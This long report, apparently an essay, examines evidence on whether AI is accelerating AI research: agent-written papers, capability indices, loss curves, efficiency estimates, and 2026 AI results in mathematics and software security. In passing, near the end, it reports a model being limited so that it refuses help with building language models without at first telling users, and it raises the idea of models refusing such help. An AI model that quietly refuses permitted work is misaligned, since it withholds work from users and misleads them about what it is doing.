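They gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the data paper a 1 ("strong reject"), but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software and a deadline extension. When the team's collaborators were asked beforehand what they expected, nine of the eleven who answered thought the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

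The agents failed at judging what to do next. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, they saw most of the same failures.

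Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The graders may also have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have since released better ones. Still, the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's figures, where agents run for long hours but people set the direction. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of runaway progress seriously, note that OpenAI's later GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

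### How much progress needs good judgement?

Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Advances such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic considers Claude excellent at this work. If so, an agent could fail to produce an original conference paper and still do most of the work that makes the next model better.

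Kirgis and colleagues concede they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, give their own view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect AI to bring quick gains where a computer can check the result, as when engineers make an existing system cheaper to run, but doubt that these gains will lead to explosive progress.

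However, incremental work is not always easy to check. The final 1–3% of performance that Lambert describes comes from many small adjustments, and judging them means weighing one ability against another. Anthropic's argument, which is strong when work has a clear measure of success, is weaker here.

Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the human choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic chose these moments because the human choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the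 models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic argues that the figures imply "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each person can direct far more work than before. But a speed-up from one model does not so easily lead to a further speed-up from the next. If a company's agents double its pace and then stop improving, the company will keep the doubled pace but will not accelerate further. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each improvement in the models must raise research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

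Cunningham and colleagues estimate that threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, but they stress that the estimate is uncertain and that the gain has been increasing.

Compute affects this calculation too. Ho and Whitfill estimated how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If the number is above one and AI does all the research, each advance can make the next one come faster. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which Chan and colleagues cite as a sign that full automation could cause a radical acceleration if no other bottleneck emerged. But when Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds and hold it fixed, the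 estimates are divided by three, and all of them fall below one.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would need figures that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced.

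## Whether AI models are improving faster, and what outsiders can see

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. Outsiders can check this by giving successive models the same tests and seeing whether scores are rising faster. This is more direct than waiting for a cure, because it doesn't depend on drug trials or slow customers. But models might be improving faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, and companies do not release everything they build.

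### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a change of pace in four measures:

- Epoch AI's own index of combined test scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of problems
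- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

To compare models that had taken different tests, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. In the mathematics index, the two are related by:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

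Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, which means steady progress, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early models only, compared its forecast with the scores from the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this.

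Progress sped up on three of the four measures, all but the WeirdML index. Two straight lines best predicted progress on those three, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models scored higher from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI therefore credits them with the acceleration, though it could not isolate the cause. Over the same few months, companies also began to use far more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and more computation for each answer.

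The finding may not extend to all of AI. The three measures that show faster progress are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to rule out a change in the pace of progress.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. Growth in the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Coding agents could do little research that year, so AI speeding up AI research is a poor explanation for either change.

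"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. The size of a point depends on the statistical model, much as it does for IQ, so this does not necessarily mean that ability is improving twice as fast. The index and the time horizon are also not fully independent evidence, because both will rise faster than general ability if companies train their models for the kinds of task that appear in tests.

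### Signs of a second acceleration

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led the writer Benjamin Todd to ask whether progress had sped up again (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). On Anthropic's version of the index, which uses many internal tests, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch AI's scale found that Mythos was roughly on trend.

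Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up on tests where it had lagged. Second, the company might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat; Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which suggests a much bigger model. Third, AI might have been learning general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible. He thought the researchers had become closer to 1.6 times as productive than the four times they reported, and that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

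He also looked at revenue and AI chip rental prices as signs of progress, since developers can't raise either by preparing for a test. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that rise came from Anthropic, which had always grown faster and was now a larger part of the total. Chip rental prices, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Both changes are consistent with rapidly improving models, but a popular new coding tool could have caused the price rise.

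METR's time horizon estimates could not show whether AI models were improving faster, because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a model could be far ahead of the trend or behind it.

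Better evidence came in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Using data that included unreleased models, METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

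OpenAI's own data show a much sharper acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

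### Why Kaplan distrusts any single measure

A loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on how far they would advance AI before they could better understand and monitor their models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve and several reasons for caution.

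His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
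| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored well below o3. Kaplan adds that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

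An index that covers both stages of training avoids the first of these problems, but it gives a different result for 2026. OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend, while Epoch AI's index and a second index, MCI, do not. METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain the difference, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more while they work on a problem, which affects index scores but not loss.

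### Doing more with the same computation

Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance, is closer to what AI researchers produce. The simplest way to measure a gain is to divide the computation used to train an older model by that used to train a newer one with the same score. If a model needed 6 × 10^25 operations and another matched it a year later with 10^25, efficiency rose sixfold. Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually estimate how scores depend on computation across many models, and then how much less computation models from each later year need for the same score.

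Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an estimate depends on how much computation each model took to train, which companies rarely disclose. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also said that people often overestimate the figure. If outsiders overestimate a new model's training computation fivefold, they will underestimate its efficiency by the same factor.

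If models can advance the state of the art with training runs of that size, better algorithms probably explain much of the recent growth in abilities. Compute still matters, because a company can use a great deal of it on the experiments that show how to train the final model with little.

Researchers can also measure efficiency by experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs from 2019 to 2025 and public training text from the same years, then compared them on fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

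That is far below sixfold, but Patel and Han measured something narrower, leaving out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods. Their models were also tiny. Many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that would not show up in a small experiment. However, better data may matter less for large models, so using tiny models may also have overstated some gains.

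### What else could have caused the speed-up

An efficiency figure doesn't show who found the improvement. As Cotra explains, a doubled pace meets Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration only if it is also plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

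In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that the apparent industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models were then the best. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Since each company has sped up once, Anthropic's change may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than at OpenAI. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growth of reinforcement learning may have given time horizons a one-time boost, equal to less than a year of progress on the older trend.

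These explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic adopted a better training method late, its progress should settle into a new straight line. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI should speed up a second time as its agents improve.

The break in OpenAI's loss looks like such a second speed-up, and reasoning training cannot directly explain it, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. But there is an ordinary explanation for this too. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used the chips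 it had accumulated, the loss would have dropped steeply without much help from AI. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not insist that it happened.

The number of chips available for experiments matters as well, and it is not the same as the compute that goes into the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives labour slightly more weight than compute, where the earlier square-root formula weighted them equally:

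software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour while the company also doubles its research compute, so that progress is twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, so less than half of the gain comes from labour. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

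Whether that share is right depends on why the company bought the chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic would not have bought the extra chips otherwise, they are part of how AI's research work sped up progress. If it would have bought them anyway with its growing revenue, the chips should not be counted as an effect of AI's research work.

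A randomised trial inside a company would separate these causes best. Managers could give similar projects the same number of chips and comparable staff, randomly choose which ones get the newest agents, and then test whether the resulting improvements still work in larger training runs. Teams share code and ideas, so some of the benefit would reach the other projects and make the effect look smaller. People used to agents might work unusually badly without them, which would make the effect look larger. A company could lose less time by giving each new internal model to its teams in random order, a few weeks apart.

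Without a trial, researchers could compare companies whose agents improved at different times, if they also knew each company's staff numbers, research compute and training methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI, which would give researchers some of this information.

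### What agents can improve on their own

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure what agents contribute to research when they work alone. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do well on small budgets and then run out of useful ideas, so an agent is better value than people only below its horizon. The budget includes the cost of experiments, including the chips they use.

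METR tried this on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. METR then started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the results again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's prices, $3,000 pays for about 20 hours of a contributor's time, enough for a 1.2% improvement.

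METR inferred that agents working alone were not having a dramatic effect on progress in the contest. The estimate of human cost is rough, though, METR's software probably made the agents run more experiments than they needed, and stronger models have come out since. The test also doesn't cover people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes another test that outsiders can run, PostTrainBench, in which an agent tries to improve a small open model's scores by training it further. In spring 2026, the best agents reached 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had tuned. Clark concludes from public evidence of this kind that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can take over.

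### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Public tests can miss an acceleration that has already happened. Companies keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

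Companies also use models they have not released. Kaplan's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

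If every model came out six months after its developer began using it, outsiders would see any acceleration in full, but six months late. A growing delay is more misleading because it also makes progress look slower. Suppose the delay lengthens from two months to six over a year, perhaps because safety checks take longer. The public then sees only eight months of development in that year, so if the pace of development has doubled, it appears to have risen by only a third.

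If a company holds back a finished model until it passes safety checks, progress continues but outsiders can't see it. Safety requirements can also slow progress itself, leaving less to hide, if they lead the company to delay training its next model, as the limits Pachocki proposes might.

Tests on public models may also understate how much AI helps inside the companies. Toner and colleagues report that staff often use new models before release, know which tasks suit the models, and adapt them to AI research. A company could widen this gap by making its public models refuse to help build rival systems. Outsiders could then learn little about the company's own agents from a poor result in a public test of AI research.

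Competition limits how long companies can hide their progress. By spring 2026 Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue, so a company that withholds a much better model for a year risks losing many customers to a rival that does not. Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in early December, which makes a delay of several months plausible. A delay of several years would happen only if a company earned more from using its chips for research than from selling access to its best model, or if all the leading companies held back together. Companies can keep algorithms secret for longer, but once they sell a model that benefits from them, outsiders can measure the improvement even if they cannot explain it.

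Secrecy can therefore more easily add months than years to the expected delay before outside breakthroughs appear, and in some fields it need not add any. A company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, and has good reason to, since the proof advertises the model and reveals little about how the company built it. OpenAI has published mathematical results this way, so it would be hard to blame a shortage of new theorems on companies withholding their models.

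## Why mathematics and software security moved first

By the end of November 2026, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and reports of flaws in widely used software were arriving several times faster than in 2025. The search for faster algorithms is much closer to AI research, yet its public records had hardly changed by August. Any explanation of the successes also has to account for this difference.

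### How METR measured the pace of discovery

In August 2026, METR gathered every public count of discoveries over time that it could find and looked for changes in pace. It marked January 2026 as the date from which an effect of AI might show. METR counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so the totals include work in which a model only helped. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but expects that some mistakes remain.

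The sharpest change was in software security. The table covers cURL (which transfers data between computers), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet connections), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. Its last column is based on the assumption that reports will keep arriving at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
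|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's part in the rise is clearest for the two smaller projects. Published reports credit AI, or a company that uses AI to find flaws, for 15 of cURL's 36 flaws, and METR could confirm AI's role in 18 of OpenSSL's 39. The share is 11% for Firefox and barely 1% for Microsoft. Some of the people who found the other flaws may have used AI without saying so. Software makers may also have spent more on ordinary security work because they feared what attackers could do with AI.

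The extra reports are not all trivial. The number of cURL flaws rated above "low" severity rose from 2 to 14. But across all its sources, METR found that serious flaws had generally increased less than minor ones.

The number of flaws that attackers use rose much less. METR cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 45% more newly published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell by about a quarter. Attackers often take months or years to use a published flaw, so growth in exploited flaws may yet catch up. If it doesn't, attackers would probably never have used many of the newly found flaws.

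METR was less sure about mathematics, but judged that discovery there had probably accelerated. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) to arXiv in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but the count is a poor measure of the papers' worth. AI had also helped to settle three problems from mathematicians' standing lists, which was better evidence, though METR still called it weak. Solutions to the far longer list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős increased in 2026, and many were credited to AI. But METR had to guess the dates of these solutions from a website whose maintainer warns against using it this way, and solutions had already become more frequent in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain.

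Optimisation, meaning the search for faster or more efficient algorithms, showed no clear change. METR followed seven records:

- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. One change credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as schedules and delivery routes, became 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 9% to 13% in each of the three releases before.
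- A public library of similar planning problems, MIPLIB, received its largest waves of improved solutions in 2019 and 2020.
- In the CIFAR-10 contest, which times the training of a small image classifier, an AI system cut the record by about 23%. Human contestants had made comparable gains before.
- Nobody has beaten the record for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia since October 2023.
- The other two records were the nanoGPT contest and the theoretical cost of multiplying matrices.

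The matrix multiplication record changed soon after METR looked at it. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have tried to lower the exponent ω since 1969. Six improvements after 2010 together lowered it by 0.0024, to about 2.3713. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. On 24 November OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes that proof as partly machine-checked. The exponent describes what happens as the grids grow without limit, so lowering it does not necessarily make existing programs faster. METR had classified this record as optimisation, but it improved at the same time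 as the mathematics records.

### The nanoGPT contest

The nanoGPT speedrun is the record closest to AI research. Contestants race to train a small language model until it predicts text to a fixed standard, all using eight chips of the same type. METR's history of the contest, published in April 2026, covers 77 record times set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

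METR sorted the records by how deep an idea each one needed. Shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a newly released software library, account for about 21-fold of the speed-up, which leaves about 1.5-fold for deeper ideas. But deeper ideas can matter beyond the contest, as with Muon, a training method later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. New ideas also became more common as contestants ran out of techniques to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

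Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, but a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, an error every human contestant had missed. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the four records, how much computation the agents used or how closely people guided them.

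By August, AI-credited records had risen to five, but they still made up a small share of the total progress. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek said that, given how much people had spent on agents for so little result, "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". The contest did speed up in September 2025, after eight months with little progress. METR thinks contestants might have been using AI without crediting it, but has no direct evidence.

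### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

METR's count ended before the year's largest results in mathematics. The first came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Weeks earlier, the maintainer of the Erdős website had named the conjecture one of the ten most important Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

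In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture states that if a formula for moving the points of a space passes a simple test, based on how it stretches small regions, then a second formula of the same kind can undo it. Alpöge and Claude found a formula that passes the test but cannot be undone. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that anyone can verify the formula extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

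The solution to the next problem relied more visibly on earlier human work. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The 166-page proof shows a breakdown when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Aaronson, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). An OpenAI model checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of an argument.

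The approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been extending it with AI's help. Tao (2026) wrote that they had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, but that outside events made them publish early. Buckmaster's account of how OpenAI reached its own proof differs substantially from the company's. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the outside force, relying heavily on AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Lean has checked that proof and people can follow its strategy, but that it still needs a proper write-up.

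On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release includes a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They also found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to conjectures.

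People had less to do with these results than with Navier-Stokes. OpenAI told reporters that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But people chose the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, and it drew on human techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

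One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought that they all fall on the middle line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's proof did not come from its standard single-prompt procedure.

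On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, published a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis and of a more general version. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read that much, so volunteers checked it by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

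One of these two was nearly new. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he built it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including bugs in proof-checking software. The same ability that found flaws in OpenSSL had also led mathematicians to strengthen their own tools.

Anthropic says people gave Claude little mathematical direction. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, prompted it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. But human mathematicians had built the theory behind the proof. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program, a decades-old effort to connect number theory with other branches of mathematics.

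Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about formulas that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had seen it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. By 2 December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, had counted dozens of open problems solved in a few months by AI or by people with heavy help from AI, and called the best systems superhuman at this work.

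These results settle the doubt METR expressed in August about whether mathematics had sped up. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the next century. People had solved four without AI, or about one every seven years. In 2026 AI helped to solve three more (the Jacobian conjecture, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis). If solutions still came at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in one year would be about 1 in 2,000. The three are not independent, since Alpöge worked on all of them, but it is hard to believe that the rate has not changed.

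None of these discoveries has yet become a product. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, though he expects some of their ideas to become useful once people understand them. Before the Navier-Stokes result, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer would not radically change weather prediction. The Riemann proof does not endanger encryption, because it describes how primes are spread out, not how to find the two primes that protect a message (Herbst 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

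### Why some fields moved and others did not

Quick checking clearly helps. A security researcher can run an attack and see whether it works, and Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. In fields that need physical experiments, each check may take months. But quick checking cannot explain why the optimisation records stayed flat, because timing a nanoGPT record takes under two minutes. Differences in checking explain at most part of the gap, since a 1% gain is easy to confuse with noise, as METR found in its July test of agents. METR's data also cannot show how much checking matters overall. The study covered fields where people can count discoveries or rank them by a single number. Such fields usually have a quick check, so the study left out most fields that lack one.

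The number of available targets may matter more. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted, and the failures mattered little because there were thousands of others to try. Security researchers can likewise move from a well-defended program to a neglected one. A contestant in the nanoGPT speedrun has a single target, which skilled people have already improved 77 times. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, a large and varied collection. But the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes were single targets that generations of experts had attacked, so being able to choose among many problems cannot be the whole explanation.

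Money helps with individual targets. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computation for Navier-Stokes, by Aaronson's estimate. In security, Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in free model use to find and fix flaws. By contrast, METR's July test on the nanoGPT contest cost a little over $10,000. But Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that most of the October theorems took between $100 and $1,000 of computation each. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. METR priced a 1% improvement in the nanoGPT contest at about $2,500 of human work, which is in the same range. So lack of money can't be the main reason that agents did so little in that contest, though the October model was newer than any that METR had tested.

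Training may also explain the uneven pace, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answers. A computer can mark optimisation work too, by timing the program, but a model needs many marked attempts to learn, and each attempt at the nanoGPT record occupies eight chips for more than a minute, even when it fails. METR lists the cost of training on a task as a possible cause of the difference in pace. If it is a cause, optimisation should improve once companies decide that this training is worth paying for, and progress should come last on problems that need long experiments.

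Secrecy could hide progress in AI research, the field that matters most here, since companies publish theorems but keep their best training methods to themselves. They have still disclosed some gains. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one piece of low-level code 23% faster, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Companies can also hold back outsiders. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's help with building advanced language models, and at first did not tell users when it did so. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the chess and image records, since no company has much reason to hide a better chess program.

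Some of the flatness comes from the quality of the data. Gurobi releases one version a year, and the latest in METR's data is from 2025, so that record could not show a change that began in January 2026. Other records move so rarely that seven months without a change would be normal. The security counts have the opposite weakness, because they rise when more people look for flaws, even if each person finds them no faster.

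The choice of targets and the poor data explain much of the contrast between fields, and training probably explains why mathematics and programming came first. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same model the same budget on new mathematical problems, unexamined software and several optimisation contests. METR's July test did part of this for one contest, but nobody has published the full comparison.

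### What the flat optimisation records imply

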